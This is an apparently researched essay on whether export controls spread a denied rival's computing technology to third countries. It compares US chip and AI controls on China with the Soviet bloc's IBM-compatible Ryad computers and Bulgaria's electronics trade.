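# The Spread of a Denied Rival's Technology to Third Countries, from Soviet Computers to Huawei's AI Chips

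## What denial is and how it could spread a rival's technology

Export controls require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses. Computers have long been among the most contested dual-use items. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union and its partners. Since 2018, the United States has placed similar restrictions on sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. Both targets built substitutes and looked for customers abroad. The Soviet bloc built Ryad, a family of computers modelled on IBM's, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, has a line of AI chips called Ascend.

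Denial means refusing technology to a state or firm through export controls, licence refusals or a ban. A third country is a state that neither imposes the denial nor is its main target, such as Malaysia or Brazil in the present dispute over AI chips. People in Washington disagree about whether denying technology to a rival spreads the rival's own technology to such countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some in the debate think the controls encourage China to make its own chips, but it also notes that self-reliance was already Chinese policy.

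A rival's technology rarely spreads as a single product. A computing service needs a technology stack, several layers that have to work together. The bottom layer is chips, such as the H20, which the American firm Nvidia modified to fit US limits on sales to China. Chips go into systems, such as servers or IBM mainframes. Networks, such as 5G, connect the systems to one another and to their users. Software, such as an operating system, makes the machines usable, and cloud services, such as Amazon's, rent them out to people who don't own any. An AI service also needs a model, the trained program that produces the answers, such as those from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Some models are open-weight, which means that anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run them.

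A country can get different layers of its AI technology from different countries, such as by running a Chinese model on American chips or renting an American cloud over a Chinese network. It may therefore depend on China or America for one layer but not for another. Both governments would rather sell all the layers together. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exports of the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to applications and standards.

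### How governments deny technology

From 1949 to 1994, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It had no treaty and no power of enforcement. Members probably relied on a gentlemen's agreement, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), and followed licensing rules they had adopted unanimously. They kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military potential, and argued mostly about the third. Their representatives met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions, which any member could veto. The system depended on exporters to report their own sales, which the CIA thought was perhaps its greatest weakness.

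A denied rival could still buy a fair amount under CoCom's embargo, which had many gaps, some of them deliberate. The exceptions that members approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, in current dollars. About half of the requests came from the United States, the member with the strictest reputation. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested this was because computers were among the most frequent entries on the embargo list and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. *Computers and the Cold War*, by the historian Frank Cain, describes how Washington let Britain sell its slower computers to the East, to keep Britain engaged in CoCom, while strictly controlling the faster ones.

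The US Entity List targets individual parties instead of blocs. It names foreign firms, institutes and individuals that officials reasonably believe to be acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or to pose a significant risk of doing so. Anyone sending a listed party the items named in its entry must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls. Huawei was added in 2019. The list has a gap because it covers only the parts of a company that it names. In September 2025 the bureau issued a rule to cover affiliates of listed firms, then suspended it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027.

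A list of this kind would achieve little if a factory in Taiwan or South Korea could make the same chip and ship it to the listed firm. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US licensing to some goods made entirely abroad. For Huawei and other firms that carry a special footnote on the Entity List, the bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* sets two conditions. First, the item, which can be an unfinished wafer, must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that the item will go into the listed firm's products or that the firm is a party to the deal.

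American export controls can cover memory chips made abroad. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies dominate the market for it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The two Korean firms make their memory with American equipment, so the United States could restrict their sales to China along with Micron's, as Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (2024). Sellers need a licence, which the government presumes it will deny, though the sales are not formally prohibited.

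### Denying the rival and denying the customer

There are two kinds of denial. In denial of the rival, the rival cannot buy inputs such as memory, chipmaking machines or the leader's finished chips. In denial of the customer, a third country cannot buy from the leader, or can buy only a limited amount or only after a wait. A single regulation may do both. In November 2026 the bureau published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which extends denial of the rival from chips to cloud computing. It restricts the supply of chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other states. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on. This is a mild denial of the customer,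 because licences can still be granted and chips for American-owned companies there are exempt on condition of reporting. A Malaysian firm that cannot import the chips may therefore still be able to rent them.

The two kinds of denial initially have opposite effects on the spread of a rival's technology. Denial of the customer raises demand for that technology by removing the better-known alternative. Denial of the rival cuts the supply, at least at first, because a Huawei without Korean memory has fewer AI chips to sell. Over a longer period, it could increase the supply instead, since a rival that cannot import has a reason to invest in its own suppliers, and its home customers have to buy from it whether they like the product or not. Much of the dispute over whether controls work is about how long that takes.

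A rival's technology is therefore most likely to spread when a government's policy is lenient towards the rival and harsh towards third countries. No government intends this combination, but a denied rival also uses third countries to get round the controls, so a government that tightens controls on the rival tends to tighten them on third countries too. The press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States both to global adoption of American technology and to stopping circumvention through third countries ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). Each new licence requirement on a third country helps to stop circumvention but somewhat hinders the adoption of American technology.

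### Why denial might cause spread, and why it might not

One way denial could spread a rival's technology is by giving the rival a reason to export. A rival that can no longer import has to pay for development itself. Much of the cost of a new chip or computer family comes before the first sale, and foreign sales spread that cost over more units. This is plausible for a bloc with a small market. It is less obviously true of China, where firms may want foreign sales but not need them, because the home market is enormous and the state has financed the chip industry since 2014.

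The mechanism is simpler when the leader turns customers away. If the leader refuses to sell, imposes a quota, or takes a year to decide, the buyer goes to a supplier that will sell. The rival needs a product to offer for this to happen, but it doesn't need a grand strategy.

Other partners have not been refused anything but worry that they might be. In 1991, *Finding Common Ground*, a report by a panel of the US National Academies, concluded that controls imposed for foreign policy reasons had seriously damaged the American reputation as a reliable trading partner. The panel's missions to Europe, Asia and Canada supported this finding. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and a lower status in the US control system, which would give governments another reason to worry. A worried buyer may accept a worse machine from a supplier that seems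 unlikely to cut it off.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the rival can also cut off a country that switches to it. In April 2025 China put 16 US entities on its own export control list and barred dual-use exports to them. It later suspended the measure, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension for only two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The targets were American, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would treat a customer in Africa or South-East Asia, but it does show that China has the legal means to refuse supply.

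Ordinary reasoning about markets suggests some obstacles to these causes. Supply may be scarce, because denial gives the rival a motive to export but also takes away some of its means to do so, and customers at home may buy whatever it can make. The products may also be weaker. When the United States imposed its broad chip controls in 2022, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips* noted that China had no home-made substitutes of equal quality. A low price or generous credit can make up for poor performance, but only for some buyers and uses.

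Buyers may also keep both suppliers. A ministry that installs Huawei equipment while still renting an American cloud adds to the rival's sales and gains bargaining power with both sides. This obstacle doesn't stop the technology from spreading, but it may prevent the spread from creating a parallel AI sphere, meaning a group of states whose AI depends *mainly* on a stack separate from the American one. Twenty countries with some Chinese chips in a few data centres would not form such a sphere.

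### Foreign availability

American export law uses the term "foreign availability" for the idea that a control loses its purpose once the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. The regulations, in the eCFR's *Title 15*, set four criteria. The item must be available in fact, from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. Quality covers function, technological approach, performance, how long the item lasts, and how easily its owner can maintain it. A brochure for a Chinese AI chip does not show that the chip is available in fact, and a shipment of a few hundred is not a sufficient quantity. The quantity and quality criteria correspond to two of the obstacles above, scarce supply and weaker products.

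The regulations also treat availability to "controlled countries", which include China and Russia, separately from availability to other countries. This roughly matches the distinction between denying the rival and denying the customer, and availability can differ between the two. A sufficient quantity for a controlled country is whatever meets its military needs, which might be modest, while a third country that wants to build a commercial AI industry might need a very large quantity. So China could make enough chips to defeat the military purpose of a control on China but far too few to replace Nvidia's in Brazil.

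This idea had more legal force under the older export law than under the present statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the National Academies, a 1988 amendment to the older law let the government keep unilateral national security controls only on items that were not available from foreign sources. The regulations let the President override this limit but require negotiations with the supplying countries' governments to remove the alternative source. The 2018 act's policy section, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, states that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally "less effective" and that multilateral controls are the most effective. It says the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific national interests.

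The duty to negotiate made sense when the other source was Sweden or Switzerland, neutral states outside CoCom that cooperated with it informally. As newly industrialising countries learned to make controlled goods, CoCom had to either stop controlling those goods or bring the new producers into the system. If the other source is the rival itself, bringing it in would mean agreeing on rules with the state the controls target.

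### What to ask of each case

Three questions apply to every case from Ryad to Ascend.

A rival's technology might have spread even without denial, because a rival that builds its own technology after a ban might have built it anyway. China set its goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten export controls, and American firms helped to equip that industry. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Diana Cappiello's thesis *Minding the Gap* (2010) argues that changes in Western controls on computers produced corresponding changes in Soviet policy. Denial may well speed up or redirect a programme that it did not start. The best evidence is usually timing, such as whether the rival was already selling to a country before the ban and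 whether the buyer had first tried to buy from the leader.

Measuring the spread of a rival's technology means finding out how much the rival delivered and whether anyone used it. Announced deals may never be signed, and delivered computers may sit unused in a warehouse. Governments and companies on both sides also have reasons to inflate the early figures, the seller to look successful and its opponents to look threatened.

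A shared compliance regime is a set of rules on AI or its inputs that states using rival stacks have all accepted, with some means of checking that they follow the rules. CoCom coordinated the suppliers on one side against the other, so it was not such a regime. The suspensions of November 2026 don't qualify either. China's pause on its 16 listings and the American pause on the affiliates rule run to about the same date in January 2027, and China's carries out a consensus from trade talks between the two governments. The pauses govern what the two countries withhold from each other's firms for two months, but they don't limit what either country may sell to a third country or what the buyer may do with it.

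## How the Soviet bloc built a common computer family, 1967 to 1980

### What the bloc could buy

The Soviet bloc could buy some Western computers throughout the years it was building Ryad. The first to reach the Soviet Union was a British Elliott 802 in 1959, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, by the American specialist Seymour Goodman (1979). CoCom's members usually approved sales. In 1974 they refused only 12 of 1,380 requests for exceptions of all kinds, and the value of the computers they approved rose from $66 million in 1972 to $168 million in 1977, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

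The low refusal rate understates how strict the system was, because governments settled many of the hardest cases between themselves at a high level. Britain's International Computers Limited (ICL), for example, planned to sell two large 1906A computers, worth over £5 million, to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the sale with President Nixon in December 1970. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the Americans had dropped their objection and that the contract would carry conditions (Hansard 1971).

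A White House memorandum, reproduced in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), set out a general American position before CoCom's 1974 review. It raised the speed limit for simplified approval from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Below that limit, CoCom would approve a sale automatically after 28 days if the buyer signed a promise of peaceful use and the seller visited the machine regularly, usually every month. Officials would review faster machines individually, which could be slow. The Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975), which examined whether safeguards could work for an IBM booking system for the Soviet travel agency, came eight months after the study was requested. Although the memorandum made it easier to sell computers to the bloc, it kept most restrictions on the technology and plant for making them.

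A Soviet institute with a good civilian reason could often buy a Western machine if it had the hard currency and could wait, but the Soviet Union could not equip its whole economy this way.

### Why Moscow copied IBM

In the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their components, and more than 30 plants were making them, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by V.V. Przhijalkovskiy, Ryad's chief designer from 1977 to 1990. The computers had no common standards. The BESM-6, the most advanced Soviet machine, used six-bit characters, and the Minsk-32 used seven-bit ones. Users also rewired their own machines, so a program written for one computer might not run on another of the same model.

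Planners wanted an upward-compatible family, a range of small to large computers in which any program written for a smaller model also runs on the larger ones. Goodman gives the example of a railway yard that outgrows its computer. If the computer belongs to a compatible family, the yard can buy a larger model and keep its programs for tracking rolling stock instead of having to rewrite them all.

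The Soviet Union had already tried to make a computer family. The Ural-10 series, in production from 1965, had three models that were hard to program and badly suited to data processing, and Goodman doubts that more than 1,000 were built. IBM brought out its System/360 family at almost the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970. A second Soviet ministry then designed machines that used the System/360 instruction set, but its engineers lacked the experience and the circuits to make them truly compatible with IBM's.

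The main attraction of IBM's design was the software. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for System/360, and many of these programs circulated openly. In 1969 A.A. Dorodnitsyn, the academician who chaired the commission on the choice of design, told a government committee that the Soviet stock of programs was roughly where the American stock had been in 1960. Soviet mathematicians had also found that IBM programs took up 1.5 to 3 times less memory than similar ones for Soviet machines, which mattered because computer memory was scarce in the Soviet Union.

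The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) adds that Moscow had a political motive, to make its allies rely less on the West for computers. The CIA was inferring Soviet intentions from outside, but its reading is plausible. Goodman also thought Moscow valued cooperation in computing as a way to bind the bloc together.

The decision to copy IBM is hard to date. A senior Soviet academician leaked it around 1964, according to Holland (1974) in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, a RAND Corporation journal, while the official history put it in December 1969. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's account suggests that the dates differ because the Soviet side made the decision several times. Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended IBM's architecture on 27 January 1967, after a debate about whether it made sense to copy a design when the embargo prevented steady access to the documents. The chief designers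 of the bloc countries adopted the architecture in January 1969.

Later that year B.I. Rameev, the designer of the Ural, tried to reverse the decision. He wanted to follow ICL's System 4 and Siemens's 4004, which both firms built under licence from the American company RCA. The Soviet Union already had some of these machines, their technology was easier to get, and the Europeans were willing to help. His opponents replied that much work was already under way and that IBM's software was better and could be obtained even under the embargo. In December 1969 the minister for the radio industry sided with them, and Rameev left the project.

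This makes it difficult to treat Ryad as simply a product of denial. Moscow had a possible Western partner and turned it down, although CoCom might have blocked part of the help. Firms under no embargo also adopted IBM's architecture. RCA was the first to do so, and Japanese companies were the most successful. Cappiello recounts that the Soviet government's 1967 resolution on computing made buying foreign machines part of the programme. The bloc needed a compatible family because Soviet computing was in disorder. The embargo mostly affected how the bloc built one, since engineers had to work from manuals and second-hand or stolen machines instead of a licence.

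### Who made what

Ryad began as a Soviet project. A government resolution of 30 December 1967 assigned the smallest machine to a design bureau in Minsk, the next to an institute in Yerevan, and the two largest to a new institute in Moscow. During 1968 the Soviet Union tried to persuade its allies to join. Bulgaria, East Germany and Hungary were fairly willing. Poland preferred its own ODRA computers, which it built under a British licence, Czechoslovakia had its own programme, and Romania looked to France. In 1969 the Soviet Union and all of these countries except Romania set up a joint commission under M.E. Rakovskiy, a deputy head of the Soviet planning agency. Romania and Cuba joined in 1973, but their contributions were still minor in 1980.

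The first series had seven models. Minsk designed the ES-1020, which Bulgaria also made. Yerevan designed the ES-1030, and a plant in Kazan built it. Moscow was responsible for the large ES-1050 and the larger ES-1060, which was delayed until the second series. East Germany developed the ES-1040 in Karl-Marx-Stadt. Hungary took the smallest machine, the ES-1010, and Czechoslovakia the ES-1021. Poland was meant to be a major producer of the ES-1030 but had built only one prototype by the end of 1975.

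The countries also divided up the peripherals, the printers, disk drives and other devices that a processor needs to be useful. Poland specialised in line printers, Hungary in graphics devices and Bulgaria in disk units. Bulgaria had started with the weakest technical base of the six, but it hoped for large Soviet orders and began building 14 plants. Nearly every Ryad installation known to outsiders had peripherals from several countries.

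According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Rakovskiy told the press that the project involved 70 plants and some 320,000 people, 20,000 of them scientists or engineers, and the partners counted 99 types of peripheral by the end of 1973. But Goodman reports that buyers could order only about half of the announced peripherals that year, and Holland noted that very little of the equipment was working when the partners unveiled the family in Moscow in May.

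Another early decision gave Soviet military inspectors final control over the designs. The Hungarians, the Czechoslovaks and some Soviet engineers objected. Przhijalkovskiy, who worked in Minsk at the time, later thought the decision had made the computers heavier, slower to develop and notably more expensive, although the defence ministry bought no more than a fifth of them. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, however, the deputy chief designer, V.K. Levin, credited military standards with improving quality. Both men were judging their own work, and neither offers figures that would settle the question.

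The integration was uneven. The Soviet Union had access to almost anything it wanted in Eastern Europe but kept much of its own computing closed to its partners. It exported more than 200 Ryads between 1972 and 1977, most of them to Eastern Europe, and took a third of East Germany's output. The CIA thought it also took about 80 per cent of Hungary's, but Goodman put the Hungarian share at about a third. Poland kept most of its few Ryads at home, and as far as Goodman knew, no Czechoslovak processor had been exported. An East European ministry that switched from a Western computer to a Ryad still depended on a foreign supplier for most sizes of machine, but that supplier was now usually the Soviet Union.

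### How compatible the machines were

A computer's instruction set is the list of basic operations its processor can perform, such as adding two numbers or fetching a character from memory, each with its own binary code. A finished program is a series of these codes. If two computers use the same codes and store data in the same format, they can in principle run the same program, even if their circuits differ.

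System/360 made this easier through microprogramming. In most models, the processor carried out each instruction by looking up a stored sequence of smaller steps, called a microprogram, rather than using a separate circuit for every instruction. These steps controlled that model's particular circuits, so an engineer with different chips could write new microprograms and keep the same instruction set. This suited the bloc well, because its factories could not make IBM's circuits but could make others that did the same job.

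Some evidence in the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that the designers of the ES-1020 first tried to use IBM's own microprograms, which were close to useless on Soviet circuits because those ran at different speeds. The Minsk plant made a small first batch, which was back for redesign within two months. The designers then wrote their own microprograms, but the ES-1020 was still not fully compatible with IBM's System/360. A System/360 program failed when Hungarians tried to run it on an ES-1020.

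The East German ES-1040 did much better. It loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran application programs without trouble. An American manufacturer that examined one also found it highly reliable.

In 1977 the CIA believed that the East Germans had tried to copy IBM's hardware down to the components, by taking machines apart and measuring them, and that they had needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes. But by 1980 its analysts had closely examined an ES-1040 circuit board and concluded that it did not appear to be based on any Western board. They admired the workmanship and thought the board more elaborate than the machine required. The processor's logic did not seem to be based on a comparable Western computer either. The East Germans had apparently matched IBM in the features that affected software and designed the underlying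 hardware themselves. If so, the 7,000 person-years, an estimate the CIA did not revise, included a lot of original engineering as well as copying.

Two members of the family were hardly compatible with the rest. Hungary's ES-1010 used a design that the French firm CII had licensed to Hungary in 1970, and the Czechoslovak ES-1021 left out part of IBM's instruction set. Both counted as Ryads because they could use the common peripherals. The ES-1021 was also included because the partners needed a political compromise.

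The bloc had copied IBM for its software, but the benefits came more slowly than the planners had hoped. It produced two operating systems, DOS ES and OS ES, with all the major features of IBM's, but Western experts judged that this took about as long as IBM had needed to write the originals. The commands stayed in English, so some Soviet operators worked with a dictionary beside them. Many IBM application programs needed more memory or disk space than a typical Ryad had, or were designed around the way American companies worked. In 1977 Soviet users were mostly running programs written for the old Minsk-32 and adapted for Ryad.

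Writers at the time disagreed over whether to call this copying. In their technical survey *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, Goodman and Davis (1978) called the family in effect a reverse engineering of System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "effective functional duplication", pointing out that nobody had ever reproduced a major computer system down to interchangeable parts. Levin rejected the charge of "direct copying" and described Ryad as the adoption of an international standard. Levin's description and Goodman's later one both mean that the bloc took over the instruction set and built its own hardware to run it.

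Levin's account differs more from the CIA's on how the engineers got their information. By his account, programmers went to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer there, and his institute in Moscow got a second-hand System/360 running in 1971. According to the CIA's 1977 report, the Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s. Both could be true, because Levin may not have known about the earlier machines or may have preferred not to mention them. By 1980 the CIA had concluded that IBM's technical documents, some public and some proprietary, had helped the designers more than the hardware had.

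### How many the bloc made, and how good they were

The CIA estimated that the bloc made 1,701 Ryads during the five-year plan of 1971 to 1975. Twelve were prototypes, and the Soviet Union made 1,370 of the rest. Output grew from 10 machines in 1971 to 206 in 1973 and 886 in 1975.

The CIA pieced these estimates together from published sources, émigrés and Western visitors to the plants. It expressed high confidence in its figures up to 1974 but called those for 1975 more tenuous, especially for the Soviet Union. The 1975 figures make up just over half of the total. The agency also had a stake in the subject, since it had taken a leading part in the study behind the American rules on computer exports.

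The production target is even less certain than the output, because the bloc never published one. Rakovskiy hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads would be available during the plan, and the CIA concluded from this that the partners had made only 10 to 15 per cent of what they intended. Goodman suggested that production might have been a third of the target, which would put the target at about 5,000 machines if the CIA's output figure is right. Ryad fell well short on either estimate, but by much less on Goodman's.

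The machines also performed below their specifications. The CIA compared the original goals for four models with what users actually had:

| Model | Main producer | Speed, planned (thousand operations per second) | Speed, actual | Memory, planned (thousand characters) | Memory, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
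| ES-1030 | Soviet Union | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The CIA's "actual" memory figures are exactly a quarter of the planned ones in every case, a larger shortfall than for speed. However, they are typical installed sizes, and the CIA knew of a few larger installations. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's table gives the ES-1020 64 to 256 thousand characters of memory, the ES-1030 128 to 512 and the ES-1040 256 to 1,024. For these three models, the "actual" figure therefore matches the smallest version on offer and the "planned" figure the largest. The designs apparently allowed for the full amount, but the factories could not supply enough memory to fill them. Users were still left with machines that had too little memory for IBM's larger programs.

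Integrated circuits were the main bottleneck. Soviet factories made few of the right type before 1974, many of those were defective, and the armed forces had first choice of the good ones. Workers wired panels by hand, while Western plants used machines. Ryad also competed with other Soviet computer programmes, many of them military, and made up only about 17 per cent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975.

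Users complained more about peripherals and repairs than about the processors. Soviet magnetic tape units were about ten years behind Western ones. Most Ryads had Bulgarian disk drives that held 7.25 megabytes, or imported drives that held 30, and the poorly made ones suffered from dust and temperature changes. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. Goodman cites a Soviet report about an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that had run its ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning. The computer kept overheating and worked three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen. The large ES-1050 had worse problems. Its circuits ran extremely hot, and some of the machines delivered to customers barely worked for long periods.

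Goodman was nonetheless more impressed than the CIA. He compared Ryad with earlier Soviet computers, whose card readers crushed the cards and whose users kept spare copies of every tape, and considered it a large advance. He thought one could reasonably call the Comecon countries together the second-largest computer company in the world. The CIA mostly compared Ryad with IBM. Both judgements can be right, but the CIA's is more relevant to whether a country that could choose its supplier would pick a Ryad.

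### Whether copying IBM made the lag longer

In its 1980 report, the CIA estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s, and it expected the gap to widen. It forecast that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of some 15 years. The bloc's designs might move closer to IBM's because it had committed itself to staying compatible, but each new generation would arrive later.

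The same report gives some reasons to expect this. The bloc had invested heavily in Ryad equipment and training and would need about seven years to recover the cost. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms, which outsiders could not get from a manual or a user group. The bloc also had to wait for IBM to release a design before copying it.

The timing of the second series fits the forecast. The first Ryads went into serial production in 1972, about seven years after System/360. IBM's System/370 came out in 1970 and 1971, and Goodman expected the Ryad-2 models that followed it to enter production between 1979 and 1982, eight to twelve years later.

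Copying IBM was not necessarily a mistake. The CIA compared the bloc with IBM, not with what the bloc might have achieved by continuing to design its own computers. The record of the Ural series suggests that it might have been further behind. The 1980 report itself credits the policy with removing many of the risks of a new computer family. By following IBM, the bloc quickly got a workable design but gave up most of its chance of catching up.

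### How separate the system was

No Western company could switch off a Ryad computer or refuse to service it, and by 1975 the bloc was making several hundred a year in its own plants. The bloc had its own finished computers, but its independence in the other layers of the technology stack was more mixed.

The basic Soviet chips, the 155 series, had the same pin layout as the 7400 series of the American firm Texas Instruments, and the early circuit diagrams were identical. Przhijalkovskiy's history indirectly supports the CIA on this point, because it describes the Ryads as cleared for patents except for their "Logika-2" microcircuits, another name for the same chips. Several countries also bought chips from the West because the Soviet Union could not or would not supply enough. Hungary's ES-1010 relied substantially on Western chips. The evidence on the ES-1040 is mixed. The CIA reported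 American, West German and Japanese components in 1977 but found in 1980 that practically all its parts were Soviet or East German. Poland's later ES-1032 used chips of the SN-74 type, the Texas Instruments designation, and the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's history attributes its much better performance to the quality of its components.

Soviet dependence on foreign technology was greatest in production machinery, which the American rules tried hardest to protect. The Soviet Union acquired whole plants for making printed circuit boards and machines for most stages of chip manufacture, through both legal purchases and smuggling. Illegally acquired presses and test equipment allowed it to put more memory into the Ryads it developed after 1974. The rules evidently made this machinery slower and more expensive to get, but didn't keep it out.

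It was difficult to tell how much Western technology the bloc's disk drives contained. Between 1972 and 1974 Bulgaria bought large numbers of Western magnetic heads, the parts that read and write data. In late 1976 American visitors to the ES-1040 plant saw many new high-capacity Bulgarian drives, but their hosts would not let them check whether the heads were Western. Some Western firms had reasons to encourage this dependence. The American company Control Data planned to license peripherals to the bloc on terms that would discourage local research and keep out its competitors, a strategy it called "limiting indigenous development", according to Phenomenal World (2021).

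Ryad therefore gave the bloc its own supply of computers, but the bloc still depended on the West for new technology. If all Western supplies had stopped in 1975, the bloc could probably have kept making its smaller models, though with fewer good disk drives and less memory. Moving to the next generation would have been much harder. The CIA judged in 1977 that the bloc could not build Ryad-2 to its specifications before 1980 without a great deal of Western machinery and know-how.

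## Bloc computers in the developing world and the end of the system, 1967 to 1991

### Ryads outside Comecon

Most exported Ryads went to other Comecon countries. East Germany also sold some of its ES-1040s to India, Yugoslavia and China. Of these three, only China was under CoCom's embargo. India and Yugoslavia could also buy from Western firms, so denial alone does not explain why they chose an East German computer.

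These sales are poorly documented. In *Zusammenstellung der im VEB Kombinat Robotron produzierten Erzeugnisse der Rechentechnik*, a list of computers made by the East German state manufacturer Robotron, Preußler and Weise (2008) count 380 ES-1040s between 1973 and 1981 but do not break the figure down by customer. If the Soviet Union took a third of them, as it did of East Germany's Ryads up to 1977, about 250 were left for East Germany, the rest of Comecon and everyone else. India, Yugoslavia and China may have bought dozens between them, but probably not hundreds.

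There is even less evidence of how the buyers used the machines. In 1982 a student at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay wrote a project report on attaching a floppy-disk drive to an ES-1030, a Soviet Ryad. Indian engineers working with the same model apparently relied on manuals from two American firms, National Semiconductor and Shugart. If so, they were willing to combine Soviet and American equipment in one installation.

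### How Bulgaria came to lead the bloc's electronics trade

Historians know much more about Bulgaria's exports, thanks largely to Victor Petrov. Bulgaria was an unlikely computer exporter. In 1960 it and Albania were the only socialist countries that had not yet made a digital computer, as Duančić (2025) notes in *Socialist Silicon Valley*, a review of Petrov's book *Balkan Cyberia* (2023). Bulgaria also had few natural resources, a debt crisis and a mostly agricultural role in Comecon. Ivan Popov, an electrical engineer who ran the state committee for science and technology, helped persuade the country's leader, Todor Zhivkov, that electronics could solve these problems. According to Christian and Petrov (2025) in *Assisting an Automatic Dream*, Popov argued that because no bloc country was truly mass-producing computers in the mid-1960s, a newcomer that invested at once could overtake East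 Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Bulgaria bought some of the technology it needed. Popov knew the head of the Japanese firm Fujitsu and obtained a licence to build a version of its FACOM computer. It was the first licence to mass-produce computers in the Eastern bloc, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing* (2025), which reports on a lecture by Petrov. Hundreds of Bulgarian engineers trained in Japan between 1965 and 1969, but the project produced only 20 machines. The training was probably more useful than the computers. Japan was a member of CoCom, so the bloc's future leading exporter learned to make computers from a firm in a country that took part in the embargo.

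Bulgaria also stole technology. Its scientific and technical intelligence service dates to December 1959, when it had three officers, according to Kandilarov's archival study of the country's electronics policy, *Електрониката в икономическата политика на България*. The service later supplied embargoed equipment and documents to Bulgarian industry, and its officers made up the entire Bulgarian intelligence station in Japan.

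Bulgaria's share of the work on Ryad included the ES-1020 processor, but its computer industry made most of its profits from memory devices such as disk and tape drives, partly because the Soviet military bought them in large quantities at high prices. Traders such as Bisser Dimitrov, who recounts his career in the Computer History Museum's *Dimitrov, Bisser oral history* (2005), arranged sales of the drives throughout the bloc. Petrov argues in his 2017 dissertation, *A Cyber-Socialism at Home and Abroad*, that Bulgaria won these markets by making full use of its political orthodoxy and its alliance with Moscow. Zhivkov reportedly said that Bulgaria was doing well because it had colonies, the biggest being the Soviet Union.

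In the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum, Bulgaria accounted for 47 per cent of the Eastern bloc's electronics exports, and the industry employed 215,000 people. Christian and Petrov put the share at over 45 per cent in the mid-1980s, but describe it as a share of exports within the bloc. That measure excludes computers the Soviet Union made for its own use, so Bulgaria may have made much less than half of the bloc's electronics. Their figure comes from a 1986 Bulgarian document on plans for the industry, whose writers had some reason to make the industry look good.

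Petrov also found that Bulgaria exported to 54 countries. Comecon had only ten full members, so most of these countries were outside it. But the number of countries is a poor measure of how far a technology spread, because a country can be counted after a single small shipment of calculators.

### Western help through the United Nations

Some of Bulgaria's Western technology arrived openly, as development aid. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), founded in 1966 to help poorer countries industrialise, also ran projects in Bulgaria, Poland, Hungary and Romania. One of its main Bulgarian partners was NIPKIP, an institute in Sofia that designed instruments and automation equipment. Christian and Petrov reconstruct the relationship from UNIDO's archives, Bulgarian records and an engineer's memories.

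In 1968 a team of five experts, with a West German leader and an American member, spent several months at NIPKIP. They found a very young staff with too little equipment, an outdated library and hardly any English. A larger project ran from 1970 to 1975 with money from the UN Development Programme. The programme cut the planned equipment from 186 items to 57, but those 57 were still enough to replace much of what the institute had. Christian and Petrov point out that the embargo was still in force, at least in theory, but they don't say whether CoCom restricted any of the 57 items. The project may therefore show how much the embargo permitted rather than how easily the UN could get round it.

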